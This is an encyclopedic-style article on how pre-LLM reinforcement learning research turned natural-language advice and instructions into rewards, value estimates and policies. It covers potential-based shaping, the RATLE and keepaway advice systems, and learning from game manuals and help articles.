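# Language-based reward shaping and grounding in reinforcement learning before large language models

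## Rewards, shaping and the grounding of language

Language-based reward shaping is a group of reinforcement learning methods that turn a sentence, such as "take the key before you go to the door", into a signal an artificial agent can learn from. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Someone has to write those rewards, and most people find a sentence easier to write than a formula. From the 1990s until about 2022, before large language models became the usual tool, researchers either built the link between sentence and reward by hand or trained it for one environment at a time. They call this link grounding, meaning the connection of words to the states, objects, actions or goals of an environment.

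The idea of teaching machines in words predates reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy, who in 1959 described an "Advice Taker" that could learn by being told. By the survey's account, the first advice-taking program to be implemented dates from 1981. It played cards, and its advisers wrote their concepts and rules of thumb as LISP expressions. Its framework had five steps: receive the advice, convert it into an internal representation, convert that into a usable form, add it to the agent's knowledge, and judge whether it helped. Language is grounded in the second step, which most advice-taking systems sidestepped, according to the survey, because their designers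 fixed the internal representation in advance.

### The learner and its task

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In most reinforcement learning, the agent initially knows neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function. Its policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state. If a run yields the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, its return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

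The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s when the agent follows that policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The second is handier, since an agent that has it can choose between actions by comparing numbers. For an optimal policy the Q-function, written Q\*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

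Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here E averages over the possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, turns the equation into an update rule. After every step it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

All the arithmetic below uses a task with three states, A, B and the goal. The agent starts in A and can step from A to B, and from B to either the goal or back to A. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.9 from A and 1 from B. In B, the Q\*-value of stepping to the goal is therefore 1, and that of stepping back to A is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

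### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

The reward in this task is sparse, meaning it is zero except at the goal. Designers like sparse rewards because they are easy to specify correctly (for example, a positive reward when the door opens and zero otherwise), but they make learning slow.

The agent has to reach a reward by chance before it can learn from it. Take a chain of N states with two actions in each, where the agent is rewarded only if it takes the correct action at every step. An agent that acts at random has one chance in 2^N per episode. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts the number of episodes before the first reward at 2^N or more, up to a constant factor. Within 5,000 episodes, a random policy solved a chain of length 11, which has 2,048 possible action sequences. An ε-greedy agent, which follows its current estimates and acts at random only in a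 small share of steps, solved nothing longer than length 8. The paper's own exploration method reached length 17, where there are about 131,000 sequences. On a similar chain, *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) found that an ε-greedy agent with 5% random actions learned nothing, even at the shortest length tested.

The other delay comes after the first success, because one-step Q-learning passes value back one state at a time. If all estimates in the three-state task start at zero and α is 0.5, the first successful run raises the estimate for stepping from B to the goal to 0.5. The estimate at A stays at zero, because B's estimate was still zero when the agent moved there. The second run raises the estimate at A to 0.225. On a chain of a hundred steps, the agent would have to succeed a hundred times before the estimate at the first state rose above zero, unless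 it also replayed stored experience. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, attributes much of reinforcement learning's need for data to temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out the long-term consequences of an action from delayed feedback.

### Reward shaping and how it goes wrong

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning of the original task. The agent trains on r + F in place of r, where F is a number that the designer attaches to each transition. (Najar and Chetouani use "shaping" more widely, for any way of working advice into learning, but concede that the literature mostly keeps the narrower sense.)

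A carelessly chosen F can change which policy is best. Suppose the trainer of the three-state agent gives a bonus of 0.5 on every entry to B, since B lies on the way to the goal. Going straight to the goal now returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever collects 0.5 on every second step, for a return of 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / 0.19, or about 2.63. The best policy under the new reward therefore never reaches the goal. In this case the bonus is safe only below about 0.21. That limit depends on the discount factor, the size of the goal reward and the length of the loop, so a trainer who could calculate it would have little need for a learning algorithm.

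Agents do find such loops in practice. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### The potential-based form

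The remedy came a year later from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a score φ(s), the potential, and pays for each transition the discounted change in that score:

F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Entering a promising state earns a payment, and leaving it costs one. Along any trajectory the payments then cancel. For three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

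[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)]

When the discounted shaping rewards over three steps are added up, the terms γφ(s₁) and γ²φ(s₂) cancel, leaving γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀). Over n steps, the sum is γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γⁿφ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, −φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

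In the three-state task, a potential of 0.5 on B and zero on A and the goal gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 for stepping from A to B. Leaving B in either direction gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Discounted by one step, that is −0.45, so the two rewards cancel both on the way to the goal and on every lap of the loop. Reaching the goal is again worth 0.9, and looping is worth nothing. The shaping still helps the agent learn. With α at 0.5, the estimate for the first step out of A rises to 0.225 the first time the agent takes it, before it has ever reached the goal.

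The same result can be proved from the Bellman equation, as Klassen (2016) does in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. The proof subtracts φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q\*, then adds and subtracts γφ(s′) inside the expectation. This shows that Q\*(s, a) − φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task, so it is the optimal Q-function of that task. Since φ(s) does not depend on the action, subtracting it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount and does not change which action is best. The same relation between the two Q-functions holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original.

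Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any reward transformation other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive constant can make the learner settle on a suboptimal policy in some MDP, unless one assumes more about that MDP. For example, Grześ points out that a designer who knows the transition probabilities can construct other harmless shaping rewards, such as one whose expected value is the same for every state and action.

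The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but the speed of learning depends on the choice of φ. The ideal potential is the optimal value function. In the three-state task that means φ(A) = 0.9, φ(B) = 1 and φ(goal) = 0. Each correct step then gives a shaped reward of zero and the step back from B to A gives −0.19, so the agent can choose correctly from immediate rewards alone. Designers don't know the optimal value function beforehand, so they approximate it. In one of the 1999 experiments, as Klassen presents them, the agent crossed a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, received a reward of −1 per step, and moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8. The potential was minus the estimated number of steps remaining, calculated as the grid distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The tests compared this potential, half of it, and no shaping. In a second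 grid the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected. This second potential encodes roughly what a list of written steps would, the kind of knowledge that language-based methods later tried to extract from sentences.

A bad potential slows learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values are initialized to the potential. A misunderstood hint used as a potential is therefore equivalent to a wrong initial estimate, which the agent can correct as long as it keeps exploring.

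### The condition on tasks that end

Most practical tasks end, so the leftover term γⁿφ(sₙ) does not vanish. The agent's actions determine which final state it reaches and when, so the term can favour one policy over another. Grześ gives an example with two final states next to each other. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10, and the state before them has potential 0. With shaping, the return is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent learns to prefer the first, even though its original reward is 0.

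His remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state where a trajectory stops, whether or not that state is a goal. Experimenters often cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, and the state the agent occupies at that moment counts as final for that run, even if it is an ordinary state in other runs. Suppose the potential on B were 2 and the experimenter stopped every run after three steps. Without this fix, an agent that went A, B, A, B would end with a leftover of 0.9³ × 2, about 1.46, which is more than the 0.9 for reaching the goal. An earlier proposal, to make the shaping reward zero on the last transition, fails because it moves the problem back one step, to the potentials of the states just before the end.

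The condition is awkward for language. A natural potential for an instruction scores how well a state matches it, but this score is highest where the instruction is complete, which is where the potential must be zero. The reward for completion must then come from the task itself, and if the task has no reward of its own, the theorem has no objective to preserve.

### Where a sentence can enter

Najar and Chetouani list the reward, the value function, the policy and the decision as points where advice can act on a learner. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, add the division of a task into subtasks. For work on language it is useful to distinguish five places. The instruction about the key and the door could go into any of them:

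- The value estimates. A program turns the sentence into a condition and a preferred action, and the learner raises the Q-value of that action wherever the condition holds, as several advice-taking systems did between 1994 and 2005. Later experience can override the advice.
- The reward. A model judges whether the agent's behaviour agrees with the sentence, and pays accordingly. LEARN, a method that researchers tried on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, adds such a payment to the game's own sparse reward.
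- The policy's input. The agent receives the sentence along with the state, so that one policy can carry out many instructions. It still needs a reward from somewhere to find out what the sentences mean.
- The choice of subgoals. A higher-level controller splits the task into "take the key" and "go to the door" and hands these to a lower-level policy. Something has to detect when each part is complete.
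- The exploration bonus. The agent pays itself an intrinsic reward for reaching something new, and a description helps to decide what counts as new. A first sight of an open door counts, while a slightly different view of the same wall should not.

Luketina and colleagues also distinguish language-conditional from language-assisted learning. In language-conditional learning the sentence is part of the task, and the agent cannot know what to do without it. In language-assisted learning the sentence only makes learning faster, and the agent could in principle solve the task without it. The theorem on shaping applies to the second case. In the first, a reward that a model computes from the instruction defines the task, so if the model rewards behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction (a false positive reward), a perfectly trained agent will produce that behaviour.

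Exploration bonuses are meant to be temporary help, but they generally lack the potential-based form, so they may change which policy is optimal. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* describes an agent that keeps walking around a room to see it from every angle, because each view is technically a new state. This resembles the bicycle agent that rode in circles, except that here the reward is for novelty. Researchers still had reason to accept the risk, because bonuses of this kind held the best results on the hardest exploration games when the paper appeared in 2017.

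### Language tools before large language models

Wherever language enters the learning problem, some program has to map words onto elements of the MDP. Researchers of this period had four main tools for this, which they often combined.

The oldest approach is the hand-built grammar. A person writes rules for the sentences the system should accept and a dictionary that pairs each word or phrase with a formal symbol. For example, the dictionary might pair "near the goal" with a test of the player's distance from the goal. The result is a semantic parser, a program that turns a sentence into a formal expression a machine can evaluate. The parser is exact and can be inspected, but it fails on any wording its author did not foresee.

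Statistical translation replaced the handwritten dictionary with one that a program estimated from examples. It was designed for pairs of sentences in two human languages, but the second language can also be a formal one of commands or goals. Given many pairs, the algorithm starts with all possible matches between words and symbols equally likely, counts how often each word occurs alongside each symbol, adjusts the probabilities and repeats. If "red" appears whenever the formal goal includes the red room, while "go" appears with every room, the probability of matching "red" to the red room rises.

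Word vectors represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in large collections of text. "Scorpion" ends up close to "spider" because both occur near words like "venomous", as Luketina and colleagues explain. This requires no manual pairing. But the vectors only relate words to other words, and contain no information about which shape on a game screen is the scorpion.

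Recurrent neural networks process a sentence one word at a time and update an internal vector at each word, so the last vector represents the whole sentence, including its word order. Researchers commonly joined such a network to another that processed the agent's observations, and trained the two together.

All four tools had to be connected to each environment separately. A test for "the block is in the blue room" applies to one simulated house and has no counterpart in a game of ladders and skulls, so a parser or network that had learned it was of no use in the game. Each method needed evidence that tied sentences to its own environment: formal translations written by a person, captioned recordings of behaviour, goal states with matching instructions, or at least the environment's reward after the agent had tried to obey. Because this evidence was expensive and reinforcement learning uses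 a great deal of it, most researchers generated instructions automatically from a small grammar and vocabulary. Luketina and colleagues found in 2019 that human-written language was still not the standard in work on following instructions.

They also noted that, as a result, a system trained this way on "fetch a stick" cannot be expected to cope with "grab a stick and come back" if those words never appeared in training. Sentence representations pretrained on general text, which were just becoming available, help with such paraphrases. They thought these representations alone would not ground an object or action that the agent had never encountered.

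## Advice compiled into an agent's value estimates, 1994–2005

McCarthy's Advice Taker of 1959 was only a proposal. In the 1990s Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin, built a reinforcement learner that could also take advice from people.

In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994), an observer watches the agent play and writes an instruction whenever one seems useful. A compiler turns the instruction into part of the neural network that computes the agent's Q-values, and training continues. Maclin called the system RATLE in his 1995 thesis at the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

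### RATLE: instructions as hidden units

The observer writes in a small programming language with conditions, actions, multi-step plans and loops. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a set of lecture slides on the 1994 paper, includes two examples. In the first, the agent should move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The second is a loop in which an agent that is surrounded, has an enemy near and can push east should repeatedly push east and move east until it is free or can no longer push.

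The compiler translates such instructions into units and weights. The agent's network takes sensor readings as input, which give the share of each sector around the agent that each type of object takes up. It outputs one Q-value per action, with hidden units in between. RATLE adds hidden units for each instruction. It extends KBANN, an earlier Wisconsin method that uses roughly correct rules to set a network's structure and starting weights.

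A simplified version of the first sample shows how a hidden unit can represent a condition. Suppose one input is 1 when an enemy is near to the west, another is 1 when an obstacle is near to the north, and each is otherwise 0. The new hidden unit receives each input with a weight of 4 and switches on when the total exceeds 6. One input alone gives 4 and both give 8, so the unit is on only when both conditions hold. A link with a weight of, say, 2 from this unit to the output for moving east raises that action's Q-value by 2 whenever the unit is on.

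The second step of the plan, moving north, requires memory, so the network gets two extra inputs. One indicates whether the first unit was on a moment ago, and the other whether the agent has just moved east. When both are on, a second hidden unit raises the Q-value of moving north. Loops work similarly, with the memory of the last step activating the first step again for as long as the loop should run.

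Q-learning then adjusts the new weights along with the others. If moving east in that situation keeps turning out badly, the weight of 2 shrinks and the agent stops following the instruction. Learning can also change the two weights of 4, which changes the situations in which the unit switches on. The observer's instructions therefore only have to be partly correct.

Maclin and Shavlik tested the method on a simple video game. The agent moves or pushes in one of the four compass directions, or does nothing, in a world with enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect. They trained an agent for 1,000 episodes, inserted one of four pieces of advice and trained it for another 2,000. A baseline agent trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada gives these averages:

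| Advice | Total reinforcement | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Survival time (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

The four gains in total reinforcement range from 30% to 52%, and all are significant at the 99% level. The other columns may be more informative because they show whether each instruction had the effect its name suggests. The advice on eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number of captures, and the advice for a surrounded agent produced the longest survival. So the agents seem to have learned to do what the observer described.

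In a second experiment, the researchers inserted the advice at the start of training, after 1,000 episodes, or after 2,000 episodes. The agents all converged to the same level of reinforcement. An observer can therefore wait to see what the agent does badly before writing advice, and the weights the agent has already learned do not seem to interfere with it.

The 1994 agent accepted only one piece of advice, which Nandivada lists as its main weakness. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, reported that later advice could bring further gains and that their method was more powerful than a naive technique for using advice. In Maclin's thesis, an agent that refined its instructions did better than one that received them but did not refine them, in experiments on two simulated test beds. This result matters for the whole approach because the observer could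 simply have programmed the agent if the unrefined instructions had worked as well.

RATLE's language was a programming language with some English words in it. A term such as "surrounded" had a meaning for the agent because someone had defined it using the agent's sensors, and the compiler could not translate advice that contained undefined terms.

### A fixed bonus in simulated soccer

Ten years later Shavlik joined Gregory Kuhlmann, Peter Stone and Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin in a project to advise a reinforcement learner in ordinary English. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) describes the project's two parts, a parser for English and a learner that takes formal advice.

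The learner played keepaway, a subtask of the simulated soccer game used in the RoboCup robotics competition. Three keepers try to keep the ball inside a 20-by-20-metre square while two takers chase it. An episode ends when the takers win the ball or it leaves the square. The keepers receive a constant reward for every time step until then, so a Q-value estimates how much longer the episode will last. Only the keeper with the ball makes decisions, and it can either hold the ball or pass to one of its two teammates. Hand-written routines control the other players.

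The keeper's state consists of 13 distances and angles. The learner divides the range of each into many overlapping intervals, called tiles, and keeps a weight for every tile and action. To estimate an action's value, it adds up that action's weights for the tiles that match the current state.

Kuhlmann and colleagues left this part unchanged and placed an "advice unit" beside it. At each decision, the unit checks the conditions of its rules against the full state of the game. If a rule's condition holds, the unit outputs +2.0 for the action that the rule recommends, or −2.0 for one it warns against, and otherwise it outputs 0. The agent adds this to the learned estimate:

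Q(s, a) = learned estimate(s, a) + advice(s, a)

Suppose a keeper has the ball and the nearest taker is 9 metres away. The keeper's learned value estimates are 7.0 for holding, 8.2 for passing to the first teammate and 6.5 for passing to the second, so without advice it would pass to the first. One rule recommends holding when no opponent is within 8 metres. This advice raises the value of holding to 9.0, so the keeper holds.

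Now suppose the advice is wrong here, and holding is worth only 7.5. The learning algorithm compares the outcome with the sum, 9.0, and corrects the learned part. With a learning rate of 0.5, the sum falls to 8.25 after the first such experience and to about 7.9 after the second. The unit still adds its 2.0, but the learned estimate for holding has dropped to about 5.9. The keeper now passes, because the sum is below the 8.2 for passing.

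The researchers wrote four pieces of advice, which they call "first thoughts" from watching the keepers train. They ran each for five learning trials and compared them with five trials without advice:

- Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres. Keepers with this advice consistently outperformed those without it.
- Pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the field if that quarter contains no opponents. This also led to better play.
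- Pass to a teammate if the passing lane, a triangle between the two players, is free of opponents. This helped too, but less.
- Do not pass if both players are in the same 5-metre strip along the edge, because noise in the simulator often sends such passes out of bounds. This had no consistent benefit, although the keepers in one trial seemed to profit from it.

In the first two results, advice led the keepers to better policies but did not make them learn faster, which was not quite what the researchers expected. They ran only five noisy trials per condition and no significance tests, so the differences between the rules are weak evidence, though the hold advice showed a consistent advantage. The test was also easy for the advice unit because the researchers widened the players' field of view from the RoboCup simulator's usual 90 degrees to 360, so that the unit would always evaluate its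 conditions correctly.

When two or more rules were active at once, the keepers typically did better than with no advice but worse than with a single rule. The researchers suggest that rules recommending different actions cancel each other out. In the example above, suppose the lane to the first teammate is also open. The estimated value of holding rises to 9.0 and that of passing to 10.2, so the keeper passes, as it would have without advice. Maclin's thesis had reported an additive effect from several pieces of advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues' slides on the keepaway project list this as a future enhancement, along with advice that speeds up learning and the unlearning of bad advice. The calculation above shows how unlearning should work, but the experiments did not include a deliberately bad rule.

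### The English parser

The soccer agents in these experiments received advice as rules in CLANG (Coach Language), not as English sentences. RoboCup teams use this formal language to instruct a simulated team in a separate coaching competition. The hold advice, for instance, tells the player to hold when no opponents are within a circle of radius 8 around it.

The parser was a separate experiment. The researchers took 500 CLANG statements that several teams had written for the 2003 coaching competition and wrote an English translation of each. A learning program called SILT then derived translation rules from the pairs. Each rule replaces a phrase with a piece of CLANG, and the parser applies the rules repeatedly until the whole sentence is formal. The paper works through the sentence "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10":

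1. "Player 2 has the ball" matches a rule for possession and becomes the condition (bowner our {2}).
2. "Pass to player 10" becomes the action (pass {10}).
3. "Player 2 should", followed by an action, becomes a directive to player 2 to carry out that action.
4. "If", followed by a condition and a directive, becomes a complete rule.

The categories in CLANG's grammar, such as condition, action and directive, serve as the intermediate steps, so a rule for "if" sentences can apply to any condition and directive that earlier rules have produced.

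The researchers trained the parser on 90% of the corpus and tested it on the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times with different splits. It translated about a third of the new sentences completely correctly and most of the others mostly correctly. This was a modest result for a restricted domain, and the conditions were favourable because the English sentences were translations of existing CLANG statements. Each therefore had an exact formal counterpart, which a spectator's spontaneous remarks might not have. A mostly correct translation can also be bad advice, for example if it names the wrong player. Testing whether a keeper could learn to overcome such errors would have required the combined system, which remained future work.

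Two links would have connected a sentence to the game. People supplied the first by writing the 500 translations. The designers of CLANG and the advice unit supplied the second by programming checks for whether, in any simulator state, a player has the ball or an opponent is inside a circle.

### Advice as a soft constraint

In 2005 the Wisconsin group, again with Maclin and Shavlik, tried another way of putting rules into the value estimates. The method, knowledge-based kernel regression, came from work on ordinary regression problems. The learner represents the Q-function of each action as a weighted sum of features of the state, and every so often recalculates the weights from the games it has stored. A rule enters this calculation as a constraint that the weights should satisfy, and the learner may violate it at a price. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer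 Learning*, write the quantity that the learner minimizes as

ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + μ × AdviceMisfit

ModelSize is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimizing it keeps the model simple. DataMisfit measures how far the model's predictions are from the Q-values estimated from play, and AdviceMisfit measures how far the model falls short of the advice. C and μ set how heavily each kind of error is penalized.

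For keepaway, the 2005 version of the hold advice applied when the nearest taker was at least 8 metres away. It required the value of holding to exceed the average for that action by one second for every metre beyond 8. Suppose the average is 8 seconds and the nearest taker is 11 metres away, so the value of holding should be at least 11 seconds. If the estimate from the recorded games is already 12, the constraint changes nothing, whereas a fixed bonus would raise the estimate to 14. If the estimate from the games is 9.5, the result is a compromise that depends on C, μ and how many other states the same weights have to fit.

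The group had to fix the method before it worked in a game. In the original formulation, a rule about the nearest taker had to hold for every possible value of the features it didn't mention. If the model gave any weight to the distance between two teammates, for example, some enormous positive or negative distance would break the rule. The learner therefore had to drop all the unmentioned features or ignore the advice. The group solved this by stating the legal range of every feature, such as 0 to 20 metres, so that the rule only had to hold for states that could occur.

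The researchers gave their keepers this rule and a second one about when to pass, and averaged ten runs. Keepers with the advice held the ball longer, and after 2,500 games the difference was significant (p < 0.01). The researchers also tried Kuhlmann and colleagues' fixed bonus on their own learner and found no improvement. The two groups of researchers used different learning algorithms and slightly different players, so this isn't a strict replication, but it suggests that the benefit of the fixed bonus depended on the learner.

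In the 2005 experiments the group set C in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, so that the total penalty for misfitting the data did not grow as examples accumulated. As a result, the advice keeps its influence however much evidence the agent collects, a side effect they do not discuss. In RATLE and in the keepaway advice unit, enough contrary experience can override a bad rule completely, whereas this learner would still be penalized for disagreeing with the rule.

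A later form of the constraint is easier to write because the adviser states only that one action is better than another, without giving a value. The constraint then requires the better action's Q-value to be higher by at least a small margin. Torrey and colleagues tested it in BreakAway, another simulated soccer task, in which three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. The advice was to prefer shooting over every other action when the attacker is within 10 metres of a part of the goal and the angle past the goalkeeper is more than 40 degrees. A random policy scores in about 1% of games, and the learner without advice reached about 50% after some 2,000 games. Attackers with the advice scored significantly more often until about game 1,750, after which the two groups performed about equally.

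### Advice as a potential over states and actions

In BreakAway the advice sped up learning and left the final result alone, which is what one would hope for from advice that does not distort the task. The theory of potential-based shaping guarantees as much for a score attached to states, but advice usually concerns actions. "If the lane is open, pass" expresses a preference between two things that a player can do in the same state. In 2003 Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the theory to a potential Φ(s, a) over states and actions. In their first version, look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

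F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The payments cancel along a trajectory as before and leave −Φ(s₀, a₀) at the start. This leftover now depends on something the agent controls, namely its first action. The optimal Q-function of the shaped task is therefore Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and it can rank the actions wrongly.

In the three-state task, the advice "in B, go to the goal" becomes a potential of 0.5 on that action and 0 on all others. The step to the goal now has a shaped value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the step back keeps its 0.81. An agent that picked the action with the larger shaped value would step back, against the advice. The agent must therefore add the potential back when choosing. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the step to the goal and 0.81 + 0 = 0.81 for the step back, so the agent goes to the goal.

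The keepaway advice unit fits this scheme, although its designers did not present it that way. If one writes W for the learned estimate and A for the output of the unit, the error that drives a one-step update is

r + γ[W(s′, a′) + A(s′, a′)] − [W(s, a) + A(s, a)]

This rearranges to r + [γA(s′, a′) − A(s, a)] + γW(s′, a′) − W(s, a). The bracketed term is the look-ahead shaping reward with the advice A as its potential, and the keeper adds A back when it chooses an action. A permanent bonus of 2.0 should therefore, in principle, leave the best policy unchanged.

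The guarantee assumes that the learner can represent Q\* − Φ. A table with one entry for every state and action can always do this, but tiles over 13 numbers may not be able to. For example, the rule about quarters of the field depends on where the players stand, while the keeper's state contains only distances and angles. If this rule is wrong in some situations, the learned part can cancel it only approximately. This mismatch could also explain why the keepers with good advice ended up with better policies. The advice unit has access to the whole field, so a good rule may give the agent a distinction that the tiles cannot represent, however long it trains.

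Look-back advice, the second version, compares the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ

The agent receives the bonus as soon as it takes the advised action and loses it on the following move. In the three-state task, stepping from B to the goal adds 0.5 to the reward at once, and the next move subtracts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which equals 0.5 when discounted by one step. The amount subtracted depends only on the previous move, so it is the same for all the actions now available, and the agent can compare their shaped values without adding anything back.

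Look-back advice has two drawbacks. The reward for a move depends on how the agent reached the current state, which the state does not record, so the value estimates average over the ways of arriving. The bonus for following advice is also subtracted only on the next move, and there is no next move if the advised action ends the episode, as it does here. The experimenter then has to subtract it on a dummy step after the end, or the agent keeps a bonus of 0.5.

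## Learning from game manuals and written instructions, 2009–2012

The English parser in the keepaway project learned from 500 pairs of sentences, and people had to write one sentence in each pair. Between 2009 and 2012, researchers tried to avoid such annotation. Their programs read a text, acted on an interpretation of it, and used the outcome as evidence of whether the interpretation was right. Most of this work came from S.R.K. Branavan, Regina Barzilay and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

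### Software help and puzzle tutorials

Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, trained a program to follow written instructions. It had to carry out 128 help articles from Microsoft's support site in a copy of Windows 2000, and follow 50 tutorials for Crossblock, a puzzle in which the player clears a grid by drawing lines that each cross an exact number of squares.

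The program reads one sentence at a time. Its action consists of a command such as a left-click, an object on the screen, and the words that it takes to express that command. It then looks for the next command in the words that remain. The policy scores every possible action with a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s, a), and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a | s) = exp(θ·φ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ·φ(s, a′))

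The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. Some features pair a word with a command, and others measure how closely a word's spelling matches the label of a button or menu item.

The researchers trained the weights by policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly without Q-values. After attempting a whole document, the program received a reward r. For each action it had taken, it then added r × (φ(s, a) − the average φ under the current policy) to the weights.

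Suppose the sentence is "click Run", the screen shows the items Run and Programs, and the only feature is 1 if a word in the sentence matches the item's label and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 0, both clicks have probability 0.5 and the average feature value is 0.5. If the program clicks Run and earns a reward of 1, the weight rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If it clicks Programs and earns a reward of −1, the weight also rises by −1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.5. Either way, the probability of clicking Run next time is about 0.62.

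In Crossblock, an attempt earned −1 if it ended in a position that made the puzzle impossible to complete, and the reward for solving the puzzle rose with the share of the tutorial's words the program had used. In Windows, checking whether a computer problem had been fixed was itself a difficult engineering task, so the researchers instead checked that at least one word in each sentence matched an object on the screen. If a sentence had no match, the program had probably misread an earlier one, and it earned −1. Otherwise the reward rose with the share of words the program had used and fell with the number of actions.

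The Windows reward is an early, crude example of a reward computed from the instruction, and it can give false positives. If the program opens the wrong window and the next sentence mentions an "OK" button, almost any window will pass the check. Branavan and colleagues acknowledged that such accidental matches could let errors through.

To measure how much the lack of annotation hurt performance, they also trained on correct action sequences that people had written out. The reward was 1 for reproducing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. The expected reward then equals the probability that the policy assigns to the correct sequence, so maximizing it is ordinary supervised learning. The same algorithm could therefore use annotations for all the documents, some of them or none. The table gives results on documents held out from training.

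| Training signal | Windows: actions correct | Windows: whole articles correct | Crossblock: actions correct | Crossblock: whole tutorials correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple baseline) | 28.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Environment reward only | 64.7% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 45.3% |
| Reward, with about a quarter of documents annotated | 72.3% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| All documents annotated | 75.6% | 52.5% | 63.2% | 63.0% |

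The Windows baseline left-clicked objects in the order the sentence named them, and the Crossblock baseline chose random valid moves. Learning from reward alone came within 11 percentage points of full annotation on Windows actions, but the gap was 15 points on whole articles and 18 on whole tutorials, where one wrong click can spoil everything after it.

All Crossblock puzzles share one goal, an empty grid, so the researchers could also train a program without the tutorials. It solved 34% of the puzzles, about two thirds of the way from the random baseline to the 45.3% solved by the program trained with them, so much of what the latter learned was probably how to play Crossblock. The same test isn't possible for Windows, because only the article specifies the task.

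In *Reading Between the Lines*, Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay (2010) extended the group's approach to instructions that leave out steps. They reported that their method could learn to map high-level instructions to commands, which earlier statistical methods could not do.

### Route directions

*Learning to Follow Navigational Directions* (2010), by Vogel and Jurafsky at Stanford, built on the Windows work but took its reward from human behaviour. It used the Map Task corpus, 128 recorded conversations in which one person describes a route drawn on their map to a partner whose similar map doesn't show the route. The speech is messy ("go vertically down until you're underneath eh diamond mine"), and nobody has marked which words describe which part of the route.

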